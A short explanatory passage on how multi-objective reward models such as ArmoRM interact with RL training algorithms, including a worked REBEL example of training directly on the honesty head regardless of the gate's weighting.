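These experiments used separate rewards rather than a reward model's single score. If a developer trained on ArmoRM's final score, the algorithm would standardise only that score and leave the heads' relative contributions within a group unchanged. If the developer instead passed the 19 head outputs to GDPO as separate rewards, GDPO would equalise their spreads, with the drawbacks described earlier.

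### Training directly on a head

A developer with access to the head outputs can also bypass the gate. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) test how well trained language models cope with changes in preferences, and one of their tests uses an ArmoRM multi-objective setting from a 2025 study. In such a setting, the mixture of objectives is part of the experiment and need not match the weights ArmoRM's gate would assign.

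Their method builds on an algorithm called REBEL, which shows why the gate weight can become irrelevant. REBEL samples two responses to a prompt from the current language model and adjusts its parameters so that

log(new odds of A over B) − log(old odds of A over B) = η × (r(A) − r(B))

as closely as possible. The odds are the probability of response A divided by that of response B, η is a step size, and r can be any reward function. A developer could use the output of ArmoRM's honesty head as r. If two responses differ by 0.2 on that head and η is 5, the update aims to multiply the odds of the more honest-looking response by e, or about 2.7. It does so even if the gate gives honesty a weight of 0.001 on that prompt and ArmoRM's final scores for the two responses are equal.
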